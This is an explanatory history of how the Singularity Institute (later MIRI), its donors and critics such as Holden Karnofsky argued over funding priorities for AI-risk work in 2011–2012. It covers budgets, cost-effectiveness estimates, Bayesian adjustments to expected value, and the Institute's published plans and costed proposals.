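# How the Singularity Institute ranked ways to reduce AI risk, 2011–2012

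## What was the Singularity Institute, and what could a donor pay it to do?

The Singularity Institute was a small charity in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than any human. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. During 2011 and 2012 its staff, donors and critics argued in public over which of its activities most deserved money. The six main candidates were technical research on how to build a safe AI, research on strategy, academic papers, outreach to the people building AI, an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and training in rational thinking. The Institute published priorities, spending plans and some cost estimates, but these include no scored ranking of the six, so readers have to infer part of its order of preference from what it planned and paid for.

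### Origins, beliefs and people

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Institute in July 2000. According to MIRI, they at first wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to see that such a machine would not necessarily share human values, and the Institute turned most of its research to that problem. The change may have been less sharp than this suggests. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the charity's stated purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A Friendly AI is a very capable AI designed to have stable goals that are good for humans.

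The Institute justified its mission by arguing that machines overtake people in one field after another, and that designing AI is itself a field. A machine that is better at it than its makers can improve its own design, and the improved machine can do the same again, which could quickly produce an agent vastly more intelligent than any person. The Institute called this an intelligence explosion. Michael Vassar, its president, wrote in the opening letter of the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) that such agents could bring unprecedented well-being if their programmers gave them stable, beneficial goals. Without such goals, the Institute expected an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. It therefore saw itself as in a race, and wanted somebody to build a Friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one.

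By 2011 the Institute had also gathered a following. It had held the Summit every year since 2006, and in 2009 Yudkowsky had started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that grew out of his essays and where the Institute found many of its recruits. In early 2011 Yudkowsky was working on two books about rationality and planned to return to Friendly AI afterwards. Vassar was pursuing a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on muddled subjects such as nutrition. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic venues. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, became a researcher, and took over as Executive Director in November. He and Louie Helm wrote together on machine ethics. Vassar stayed on as president without a salary and left during 2012 to start a medical advice company. The Institute's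 first strategic plan, of August 2011, therefore dates from Vassar's time in charge, while the costed proposals of 2012 date from Muehlhauser's.

### The money

The best short account of the Institute's finances is a set of notes by Holden Karnofsky, a sceptic who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He interviewed Jasen Murray and other Institute staff in February 2011. They told him that the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Fellows stayed for a few months at a time and received room, board and, in some cases, a stipend of $1,500 a month. The four salaries and the fellows programme come to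 roughly $406,000 a year, which leaves less than $100,000 for everything else. The Summit earned slightly more than it cost.

Both sides treated these as rough estimates, and Willey later wrote that gross receipts for 2009 had been $631,794. A prospective donor who went through the tax filings for a LessWrong post, *SIAI* (2011) (short for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the charity's full name), found a broadly similar picture. A few large donors supplied most of the revenue, reserves would not have covered a year of operation, and the charity had reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. The filings also listed $95,000 for Yudkowsky in 2009. He explained that the payroll company had booked his first month's pay for 2010 in the wrong year, which would put his pay at about $88,000 a year.

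The institute was small enough for a single donor to affect what it could do. A gift of $36,000 equaled a researcher's salary for a year, and Thiel alone had provided between a third and a half of the institute's income.

### Why donors were asking

GiveWell recommended charities to donors based on evidence. In its *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that people had asked "several times" for a view on the value of donating to the Institute. He answered that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute did not look like a strong opportunity for a donor. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, later said that interest from GiveWell's audience was part of the reason the conversations continued.

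In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky asked whether the Institute was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold", which existing donors should keep supporting, or a "sell". He did not decide then, but said he saw few achievements that would impress outsiders. Staff thought this was a fair view for an outsider to take. They also named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor, as one of their most impressive supporters. Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind, and the two spoke in May. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn says that the Institute's most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. Tallinn was praising work the Institute had already done, but donors in 2011 were being asked to pay for what came next. A year later Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique,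 and Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, accepted a good part of it.

In its August 2011 plan, the Institute listed greater transparency to donors as an opportunity and promised to publish its tax forms and independently prepared accounts. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled spending more than a hundred hours as an intern working with everyone in the organisation to write that plan. Within hours of his appointment as director, he invited questions on LessWrong, and he answered many of them on camera.

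The donor who had read the tax filings advised others to ask the staff where the Institute was "only limited by a lack of cash". In June 2012 the Institute came close to answering with a series of posts, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*. The Institute said each post would make a concrete proposal with cost estimates, but the posts on building a Friendly AI team and on outreach to AI researchers list activities without estimating their costs.

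### Six things a donation could buy

Friendly AI research was the most ambitious of the six. The Institute was working on its theory, and staff said a central question was how to build something that keeps the same overall goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. The Institute also hoped to assemble an "FAI team" of exceptional mathematicians. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* explains that in 2012, money for this would go toward finding candidates, training them, and trying them out for three months, as well as toward a bookkeeper and a better website. Once the groundwork and the people were in place, a full project might cost several million dollars a year, several times the Institute's whole budget.

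Strategic research meant studying how AI might develop and which interventions would help, not technical work on AI's design. A donation would pay researchers to do work such as estimating the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, or modeling the paths that might lead to an intelligence explosion.

Academic papers could report either kind of research. A donor who funded them was paying for the extra work of writing for scholars, and staff told Karnofsky that they wanted prestige and contact with the wider intellectual world in return. For example, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) draws on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. It recommends "ideal preference" theories, which are based on what people would want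 under ideal conditions, as a starting point for machine ethics.

Outreach to AI researchers was meant to make the people who might build AGI more careful. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* proposes conversations with leading figures such as Shane Legg and Josh Tenenbaum, along with introductory papers. The Institute was also studying what had led some scientists to change course out of concern about their own field. Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the Manhattan Project, and Paul Berg joined a moratorium on recombinant DNA.

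The Singularity Summit drew about 1,000 people a year to hear speakers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The Institute valued the event for publicity, income and the occasional researcher it brought in. Tickets and sponsors covered the costs, so a donation could at most help the Summit grow. The Institute sold it to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012.

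Rationality training taught people to reason better, using methods from probability theory, decision theory and cognitive science. The Institute ran a "Minicamp" and a longer "Boot Camp" in 2011, then moved the work into a new organization, which it named the Center for Applied Rationality in spring 2012. Of the six, this was the easiest to picture paying for. The donor who studied the tax filings had first pledged to pay for one person's place at the Minicamp, hoping that a graduate might go on to solve an important problem.

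The Summit and the training also served as movement-building, which means gathering supporters, donors and recruits for later work. This complicates any comparison, because most of a course's value might come from one mathematician who stays rather than from what it teaches.

### The terms of the argument

People who compared these options used several ideas from economics and decision theory, including expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the comments under his 2010 post, Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion untimely deaths, or one expected death, if he had high confidence in the numbers. He did not have that confidence in the Institute's case. He compared its appeal to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger tells an unsupported story about gigantic stakes, and the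 listener seems obliged to hand over money because no one can say exactly how unlikely the story is.

Nick Beckstead, another commenter, replied that a donor needs only a lower bound on the probability, not a precise figure. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower existential risk by one in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives in expectation, not counting future generations. Karnofsky answered that he was not comfortable setting any lower bound on the Institute's chance of success. The two disagreed more about the evidence than about the arithmetic. The Institute's staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that others might make the mugger's argument on their behalf but that they did not make it themselves.

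A marginal donation is the next dollar given, and its value is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. For example, the Summit may have been one of the best things the Singularity Institute did, but the Institute expected it to keep growing without additional funds, so an extra dollar for it might have changed very little.

An organisation's room for more funding is the amount of extra money it could use well. In February 2011 staff said they had no immediate plans for more money, apart from possible projects such as Vassar's panel and better premises. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote under the GiveWell post that representatives had since implied the opposite without giving him details. Muehlhauser later objected that Murray's answers in the interview had not represented the Institute well, and pointed to the strategic plan, which lists what another $500,000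 a year would pay for, beginning with two more full-time researchers.

Under comparative advantage, who should do a job depends on what each party gives up by doing it. Suppose a researcher can spend a week either teaching a course or working on Friendly AI, and an outside teacher can run the course almost as well but cannot do the research. The researcher should leave the course to the teacher, even if the researcher would teach it slightly better. In 2011 the Institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to catastrophic risks from AI. That claim depends heavily on the word "dedicated", since the Institute also named Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a possible partner. But if the claim was roughly right, the Institute gave up research that few others were doing whenever its researchers spent time on work that others could do.

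All of this assumes that the work helps. Ian Turner, commenting on the same GiveWell post, asked what would follow if a charity that tried to reduce existential risk ended up causing the catastrophe. Muehlhauser and Salamon had a principle that bears on this worry, differential intellectual progress. LessWrong's *differential intellectual progress* quotes their definition, "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, it means that knowledge of how to make AI safe should advance faster than knowledge that only makes it more capable. Following it could mean publishing less. When Karnofsky remarked in 2011 that the Institute had little to show in the way of patents or commercially viable innovations, staff replied that publishing generally useful knowledge about building AGI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky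 doubted that the danger outweighed the benefits. He thought the Institute could sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software, and gain profit, prestige and a hard test of its abilities. Staff broadly disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question among themselves.

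## How did the Institute put a value on a donation?

The Institute had no official figure for how much good a dollar did. The number that donors repeated came from a talk that Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. She said that $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives", and that half a day of someone's time would save about as many. People were still citing the figure in the summer of 2011, when a group of supporters offered to match donations up to $125,000. In the comments under the appeal on LessWrong, one reader wrote that they would donate if eight lives per dollar was true. Another thought that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that was probably wrong.

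### Salamon's calculation

The talk, "How much it matters to know what matters", was mostly about estimation in general. According to The New Atlantis (2009), which reported from the conference, Salamon complained that people act out of habit or to fill a role. For example, they spend four years in medical school because being a doctor seems important, without ever doing basic research on salaries. She wanted people to write down rough estimates first, and the AI calculation was an example of how to do so.

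The same report records two of the inputs. Salamon put the risk from AI at 7%, which the reporter took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending, and the number of lives at stake at about 7 billion. Multiplying them gives 490 million expected deaths. The remaining factor is the share of that risk that a dollar removes, and it follows from the answer. Eight lives per dollar is one part in about 61 million of 490 million, so the whole calculation comes to:

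7 billion lives × 0.07 × (1 ÷ 61 million) per dollar ≈ 8 lives per dollar

The last factor is an inference from the result, and Salamon may have reached it through several smaller steps. Even so, anyone who believed the figure had to accept that each dollar lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 875 million, slightly more than the cautious minimum that Nick Beckstead had suggested to Karnofsky for a lifetime of donations. Doubling the Institute's $500,000 budget for one year would have lowered it by about one in 1,750. If every dollar did as much as the first, $61 million would have removed the danger from AI altogether. The price of time looks more ordinary, since half a day for $100 comes to roughly $50,000 for a working year, close to what the Institute paid its staff.

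Salamon warned the audience, "Don't trust this calculation too much." She said it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and that anyone who found that the stakes might be high should redo it more carefully. But she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people, she said, and "the bargain seems robust". If AI improved gradually instead of in a sudden leap, she said, the estimate might fall by a factor of ten but would still be an unprecedented amount of good for the money.

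Salamon later gave up the second claim. In 2013 a critic republished the number as eight lives per dollar donated to MIRI. Muehlhauser objected that this left out the warning, but he also said that the estimate was nowhere near as robust as Salamon had claimed. Salamon agreed. The question seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and her estimate of a donation's effect was lower, "though still high". Supporters also argued that the figure had always been about making AI go well by any route, not about the Institute in particular. If they were right, a donor could not use it to choose between organisations, let alone between one organisation's projects.

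### Which input matters most?

The calculation only multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the answer tenfold. $100 saves 80 lives if the risk from AI is 0.7% instead of 7%, or if a dollar removes one part in 610 million of the risk instead of one part in 61 million. The inputs differ in how wrong each could be. Demographers know the number of living people to within a few per cent. The risk might be far below 7%, but it cannot be more than about fourteen times higher, because it would then pass 100%. The share of the risk that a dollar removes has no comparable constraint. It could be ten times Salamon's figure, a thousandth of it, zero, or even negative if the work backfired.

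Nobody knows this quantity well, even for better-studied dangers. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, by Michael Wulfsohn, uses asteroids and climate change to estimate roughly what it would cost to cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01%. Tracking asteroids and learning to deflect them would cost about $250 million a year, and Wulfsohn assumed that this would stop half of the impacts large enough to kill everyone. Such impacts are so rare that the programme would lower the chance of extinction by only 0.000043% between 2015 and 2100, so a cut of 0.01% at the same rate would cost about $58 billion a year. The lowest estimate was $1.1 billion a year, for deliberately engineering the climate, and the highest was about 3,000 times as much, $3.5 trillion a year, for cutting carbon emissions.

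At Salamon's rate, a single payment of about $87,500 would buy the same 0.01%. The difference from Wulfsohn's prices does not refute Salamon's rate. Wulfsohn pointed out that his prices are for complete solutions, and that the first dollars in a neglected field probably achieve more than later ones. He also thought his results were too approximate to show which way of reducing extinction risk is the most cost-effective, which is the kind of question the Institute's donors were asking.

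People can err just as badly by setting the value too low. A critic quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) supposed that $1,000 given to MIRI might lower the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.00000000000000001, and complained that such values are "literally just made up". Per dollar, this is about a hundred billion times less than Salamon's figure. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the critic's own number. At that rate a trillion dollars would lower the risk by only one in a hundred million, a claim that would need a good deal of evidence.

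### Why the figure could not rank the options

Suppose that a dollar spent on intervention *i* lowers the probability of extinction by *d*ᵢ, and that humanity's survival is worth *V*. The expected value of the dollar is *d*ᵢ × *V*. A donor who wants to compare Friendly AI research with the Summit divides one product by the other:

(*d*research × *V*) ÷ (*d*Summit × *V*) = *d*research ÷ *d*Summit

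*V* cancels when two candidates are compared. If research lowers the risk by two in a billion per dollar and the Summit by one in a billion, research is twice as good whether *V* is 7 billion lives or includes trillions of people who have not been born. Salamon's 7% cancels too, because *d*ᵢ is the 7% multiplied by the share of it that a dollar removes, and the 7% is the same for every candidate. So the two inputs that the reporter wrote down don't affect the ranking. It depends entirely on the third, the share of the risk that a dollar removes, which was the least known.

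The cancellation is exact only if the candidates reduce the same risk and do nothing else of value. Rationality training might also have made its graduates better at other things, and a donor who cared about those would have to add them in. The candidates' values also depend on one another. A Summit that attracts a brilliant mathematician does more good if the Institute can afford to hire them, so *d*Summit rises with the money available for research.

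*V* does matter when a donor compares AI risk with a different cause. In 2009 GiveWell expected VillageReach, a charity that improved the delivery of vaccines, to save lives for under $1,000 each. At $1,000 per life, a dollar for AI risk would have done as much good as a dollar for VillageReach even if Salamon's figure was 8,000 times too high. For anyone who also counted future generations, the figure could have been too high by a much larger factor. This is probably why it impressed people. It was an argument for bringing money into the field, but it had no bearing on how to divide that money.

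When the Institute priced its proposals in 2012, such as its plan for a research wiki, it estimated what the work would cost but not how much it would reduce risk. Its staff also disagreed about how donations to different organisations compared. One staff member wrote on LessWrong that Yudkowsky tended to be more forceful on the subject. The staff member was less certain how much a donation to the Institute reduced risk, compared with one to the Future of Humanity Institute or to Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity.

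### Karnofsky's adjustment

In August 2011 Karnofsky argued on GiveWell's blog that donors should not take expected value estimates literally, even if the estimates are unbiased. He reasoned that a rough estimate is only one piece of evidence, and that a donor should combine it with their prior, which is what they already believed about how much good a charity is likely to do.

In the simplest case the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance *p*. Zero can stand for an ordinary use of the money. Somebody then produces an estimate *e*, whose error is also normal, with variance *s*. Bayes' rule combines the two by weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so that the less certain number counts for less:

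(0/*p* + *e*/*s*) ÷ (1/*p* + 1/*s*) = *e* × *p*/(*p* + *s*)

Suppose an estimate is 10 and the prior variance is 1. If the error variance is also 1, the estimate is as reliable as the prior and the adjusted value is 10 × 1/2 = 5. If the error variance is 100, the adjusted value is 10 × 1/101, or about 0.1. In the second case, the variance of the donor's belief falls only from 1 to 0.99, so their view of the charity should barely change.

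Unlike *V*, this correction does not cancel, because each option has its own *s*. An option with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 1 has an adjusted value of 1, which ranks it above the option with an estimate of 10 based on very weak evidence. Applied to the Institute's work, the adjustment favours whatever has the best evidence and counts heavily against speculative research. But the formula requires an *e* and an *s* for each of the six candidates, and no one had produced any of these values. Karnofsky's argument therefore gave donors a reason to distrust a ranking by headline numbers, but it did not provide another ranking.

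Charity evaluations from those years support him on the main point. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that a donor could save a life for $200. Within a few years GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, had reached about $1,600, and GiveWell expected it to rise further. These estimates drew on field data about interventions already carried out many times, so there was no reason to expect a smaller error in estimates for AI.

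### Does the adjustment defeat existential risk charity?

Readers on LessWrong argued over the same point less formally. Some held that a donor's prior for a claim like eight lives saved per dollar should be very low, and that only a lot of evidence could overcome it. Others saw no reason for such a low prior, because they could imagine many worlds in which a little effort at the right moment has an enormous effect.

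Defenders of existential risk charity had a good reply to Karnofsky, which was that the normal distribution decides the answer in advance. Its tails are so thin that, with a variance of 1, it gives a true value above 10 a probability of about one in 10²³. If the unit is one life per $1,000, Salamon's figure is 8,000 units from the mean, and a donor would have to measure the effect of a dollar to within about one unit before the formula allowed even half of the estimate. No one can measure the effect of research on a one-off event that precisely. A donor who adopts this prior has in effect assumed that no charity can be thousands of times better than GiveWell's best. That assumption implies that extinction is very unlikely, or that a small field can do almost nothing about it, and the donor ought to argue for one or the other.

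A prior with thicker tails gives a different answer, with AI risk still ahead of VillageReach after the adjustment. Suppose the bell curve describes the exponent when value is written as a power of ten. The prior centres on VillageReach's $1,000 per life, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Salamon's estimate is 8,000 times better, or 3.9 powers of ten. If it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, or three powers of ten, the error variance is 9 and the adjusted exponent is 3.9 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.39. The middle estimate for AI risk then falls from 8,000 times as good as VillageReach to about 2.5 times. The average is about 27 times as good, because it includes a small chance that the effect really is huge.

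In another version of the reply, the prior describes the share of total existential risk a dollar might remove, instead of the number of lives it might save. The comparison then no longer depends on the astronomical number of future people. Saving lives today may also lower existential risk slightly by affecting how the world develops, so the gap between that kind of charity and direct work on the risk is not astronomical either. People who made this argument still guessed that direct work would be more effective, because so few people had worked on the risk and the easiest gains were probably still available. They admitted that this argument was vague.

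The reply rebuts the idea that existential risk charity must fail as a class, but it gives much less support to any particular estimate, which must still be reduced according to how wrong it might be. It also leaves the problem of bias, which the formula does not cover. Karnofsky had allowed for random error, which is as likely to make an estimate too low as too high. One sceptic noted that the beneficiaries of donations put a great deal of effort into arguments for giving to them, while almost nobody develops the case for keeping the money in the bank until a better opportunity appears. A donor who adds up the available arguments will therefore get too high a total.

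### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment he had raised against the Institute in 2010. Yudkowsky himself had introduced it in a 2007 post. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. If the victim gives the threat a probability *q*, and it concerns *N* people, the expected loss from refusing is *q* × *N* lives. Whatever *q* the victim starts with, the mugger can easily name a larger *N*, and the victim's doubts do not seem to grow as fast as *N*, so someone who simply maximises expected value ends up paying.

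Karnofsky answered that the error in a claim grows with the size of the claim. Suppose the standard deviation of the error equals the estimate, so that the variance is *s* = *e*². With a prior variance of 1, the adjusted value is *e*/(1 + *e*²). A promise of 10 is then worth about 0.1 (the second case worked above), and a promise of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. Past a certain point, the more the mugger promises, the less reason there is to pay. This solves the mugger problem, though it again relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution.

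The Institute's staff had told Karnofsky that they did not rest their case on tiny probabilities. Salamon's figure gives a dollar only about a one in 875 million chance of making the difference, but it is compatible with that claim because the chance per dollar is a small share of a much larger one. On Salamon's numbers, a few tens of millions of dollars would have removed a good part of a 7% risk, and there is nothing strange about paying for a share of that. This differs from a Pascal's mugging, where paying the mugger a million times over would not make the story likely.

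The defence works only if the project as a whole had a reasonable chance of success, and people disagreed about that as much as they did about lives per dollar. In a later LessWrong discussion, *How does MIRI know it has a medium probability of success*, one participant was asked how likely it was that MIRI had been valuable, supposing the future had gone well, and answered more than 10%, and maybe 50%. If a good future has an even chance, the 10% becomes 5%, and "valuable" covers much smaller contributions than averting a catastrophe. Another participant expected the problem to be far easier than MIRI did. They argued that as long as AI was not vastly superhuman, its designers could test copies of it in detail, read its internal states and adjust its desires and inhibitions, none of which anyone can do with a human being. On that view, a good future might well arrive without much help from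 MIRI.

Without trying to settle the probability, Karnofsky told the staff that he would not endorse the project, however great the possible benefit, until it passed "basic hurdles of credibility and workable approach". In May 2012 he explained at length, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why he thought the project had not passed them.

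## What orderings did the Institute publish in 2011 and 2012?

By the time Karnofsky's critique appeared in May 2012, the Institute had been publishing its priorities for most of a year, in a strategic plan, fundraising appeals and LessWrong posts. It published lists of aims, two levels of funding, a list of possible projects with some prices, and advice about which kind of work should come first. These order different things, and a donor who read them all as rankings would have found them contradictory. The Institute did not number or score the six candidates by value in any of these publications, and neither did its staff in the comments under them.

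### Before the plan

MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) introduced an appeal that ran from December 2010 to 20 January 2011. It defined "optimal philanthropy" as getting the most expected future benefit to humanity from each dollar. It named research, the Summit and public education as the Institute's ways of making a difference, but did not suggest which of the three gave the most per dollar.

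Donors may not have minded. The Institute had let them pay for particular papers in 2010, but few did. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), Carl Shulman recalled that donors had funded only two papers that way and that most of the money had gone into general funds.

The post itself contains the nearest thing to a score for any one of the six. It came from participants in the 2011 Rationality Minicamp, and one commenter was careful to point out that the Institute did not endorse it. The participants wanted to know what a dollar would achieve if it went towards persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously. They assumed a 10% risk from AI, and supposed that 100 good papers at $100,000 each would win over 30% of researchers. In their model humanity survives if the one researcher who makes the breakthrough happens to be careful:

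0.10 × 0.30 ÷ (100 × $100,000) = 3 in a billion per dollar

With 7 billion people alive, this comes to 21 lives per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", which looks like a slipped decimal point. Guy Srinivasan, one of the donors behind the Institute's matching fund that summer, then argued for cutting the estimate about tenfold, because somebody else might build an unsafe AI before the careful researcher had a safe one. He argued for cutting it about another thirtyfold because most of the researchers who agreed about safety would not act on it well enough. That leaves 0.07 lives per dollar, or about $14 a life.

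Neither figure was enough to rank the candidates without similar figures for the others. One reader asked whether the Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute shouldn't pay for a systematic search for strategies and a comparison between them. The reader also asked whether anyone had done the same calculation for safety regulation or for building a Friendly AI directly.

Yudkowsky compared two of the candidates, though without numbers. In the same discussion he wrote that academic persuasion only bought time, and that the return on the effort "seems to be pretty low". He added that if persuasion were enough, he would have put nearly all his work into publicity and academia instead of trying to assemble a Friendly AI team. This is a clear preference about how Yudkowsky should spend his effort, which is not quite the same as how a donor should spend money. Jaan Tallinn had leaned the same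 way in May 2011. In the conversation that he and Karnofsky edited, Tallinn said that tools for dealing with the problem were "clearly" more valuable than awareness of it. Karnofsky answered that the question was whether this team could build the tools at this time.

### The Strategic Plan of August 2011

The Singularity Institute's plan set out three core strategies. The first was to solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields. The second was to gather people, money and other resources, and the third was to make the organisation work better.

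The plan later lists four "top priorities" for 2011–2012 and gives a reason for each. The first was public-facing research, which would advance the mission directly and make the Institute more credible, helping it to raise money and work with talented people. The second was outreach, education and fundraising, because the rationality community had been a critical source of money and recruits. The third was organisational effectiveness, which meant adopting the usual good practices of non-profits. The fourth was the Summit, which brought publicity, income and occasional recruits.

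The plan's lists order the same activities differently, so the near-term priorities are hard to read as a ranking. They start with papers and end with the Summit, but the second strategy starts with the Summit, followed by LessWrong, academic papers, the volunteer programme and grant applications. Friendly AI theory is the first of the three strategies, but it is not a separate item in the near-term priorities. Rationality training appears under the third strategy, as something for a new organisation to take over. More plausibly, the strategies describe what the Institute was for, and the priorities describe what it expected to be busy with over the next year.

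The two funding levels are more informative for a donor. Level One assumed that fundraising stayed the same. Besides Yudkowsky's planned return to Friendly AI, it included a redesigned website, a larger volunteer programme and four to eight more research associates. Level Two assumed another $500,000 a year, which would have roughly doubled the budget. The Institute would hire two full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for young people with exceptional results in mathematics or computing contests. It would also offer large prizes for solving important problems, host professors on sabbatical, and hold workshops.

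Every addition at Level Two was for research or for finding people who could do it. None of the extra money was meant for the Summit, the website or training adults in rationality. This is the best evidence from 2011 of what the Institute wanted from a marginal donation, but it is rough. At Salamon's salary of $36,000, two researchers would have cost $72,000 of the $500,000, and the Institute did not say how it would divide the rest. Activities in Level One were not necessarily more valuable, and may only have been cheap enough to do already.

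One reader, who thought mathematicians care more about a good open problem than about cash, asked whether the Institute should formalise its problems before offering prizes for them. A member of staff agreed and said the work had begun. The same reader asked why the Institute planned to spin off rationality training but not the Summit. Staff explicitly ordered the two spin-offs, answering that the Summit might be spun off too at some point but that spinning off the training was "the higher priority".

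The fundraising appeals before and after the August plan both put the Summit first. In July, MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) listed seven plans for the coming year, starting with the Summit and the papers and ending with new sources of funding. In December, MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 towards "a bigger and better Singularity Summit", research papers and a new website. According to the August plan, however, neither the Summit nor the website needed extra money. Neither appeal's list of plans mentions a Friendly AI team. The Summit may have come first because it was the Institute's most visible activity, and an appeal has to attract people as well as inform them. A donor who wanted to know what an extra dollar would do would have learned more from Level Two than from the appeals.

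### The nine proposals of 2012

Muehlhauser's series of LessWrong posts went further, because it attached prices to some of the options. He described the series as a list of things the Institute was already doing or could start almost at once with enough money. The nine posts appeared within two weeks. *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, the index to the series, also shows how many points LessWrong users gave most of them:

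| Posted in 2012 | What a donation would buy | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | A scholarly wiki on AI risk | 28 |
| 27 May | Papers by outside academics | 38 |
| 31 May | Short introductory primers | 35 |
| 1 June | A write-up of open problems in Friendly AI | 33 |
| 1 June | A larger community of AI risk researchers | 26 |
| 2 June | Ways to reach young mathematicians and programmers | 10 |
| 2 June | Outreach to AGI researchers | 21 |
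| 6 June | Strategic research | 13 |
| 6 June | Groundwork for a Friendly AI team | 39 |

Muehlhauser posted the proposals as he wrote them, not in order of merit. He introduced the first, the wiki, as "just one example" of what donations could buy. The only scores in the series are the points, which measure how much readers liked a post.

The wiki had the most detailed budget. In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), Muehlhauser estimated $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, and $30,000 for design and hosting. The total was $462,000 over two years, nearly as much as the Institute had spent on everything in a year. He called these ballpark numbers and said he was still estimating. The staff figure is uncertain because he equated 1,920 hours with 80 hours a week for 24 months, when it is actually 80 hours a month. Working 80 hours a week would take about 8,300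 hours and cost about $208,000 at the same hourly rate.

The smaller projects were much cheaper. According to *Short Primers on Crucial Topics* (2012), each primer would cost $5,000 and take 80 hours of its main author's time, and a translation would cost another $2,000. One reader had heard from a publisher that good translators charged about €8 per thousand words, or a little over €100 for 14,000 words, though Muehlhauser's figure also covered checks by several translators. *Building the AI Risk Research Community* (2012) puts the cost of a survey paper at $5,500, plus 30 hours of Muehlhauser's time. The write-up of open problems would cost $40,000 and take 250 hours of Muehlhauser's time and two months of Yudkowsky's.

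Even a complete cost estimate could mislead, as Yudkowsky's two months show. At his salary of about $80,000, they would cost about $13,000. But the Institute had nobody who could replace him, so what it really gave up was whatever else he would have done in that time.

Several proposals had no finished cost estimate. The figures for the wiki were provisional, and the post on the research community has "No cost estimate yet" beside a plan to turn some sessions of an existing AGI conference into a separate conference. The post on outreach to AGI researchers has no prices, and neither does *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, the proposal with the most reader votes.

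On the first day of the series, Kaj Sotala, who did research for the Institute, objected under the wiki proposal that almost any use of money can be made to sound attractive. He wrote that the question in budgeting is "would this be the most useful thing", not whether it would be useful. He recognised that writing up every idea might take too long, but suggested that brief descriptions of the top three alternatives would help. Muehlhauser replied, "Yes, that is the question we're always asking ourselves", and promised to explain other uses for the money over the next couple of weeks. He opened the second proposal by quoting Sotala's objection and agreeing with it.

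Muehlhauser kept the promise and the list of options grew, but the Institute never published a comparison of them. Sotala had asked for the alternatives so that readers could compare them. Another reader suggested three things to do instead of the wiki: write down the staff's unpublished ideas, improve LessWrong's existing wiki, and turn AI risk into a proper academic field. Muehlhauser answered that all three were already under way, which may well have been true, but he did not choose between them and the wiki. Readers made some comparisons themselves. One weighed cutting public engagement to pay for research, and pointed out that engagement brought in the money and recruits that research depended on. Another, having seen the first three proposals, thought the wiki was still "worth doing first" because it would fill in the details of the argument. In June John Maxwell invited more suggestions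 in *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* (2012), and advised people to think of their own before looking at Muehlhauser's list.

### From movement-building to research

MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal published in July, linked to the series for anyone who wanted to know what the Institute would do with extra money. Donors could also earmark gifts for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which now ran rationality training, one of the candidates. The Institute promised to spend all other gifts only on "Singularity research and outreach".

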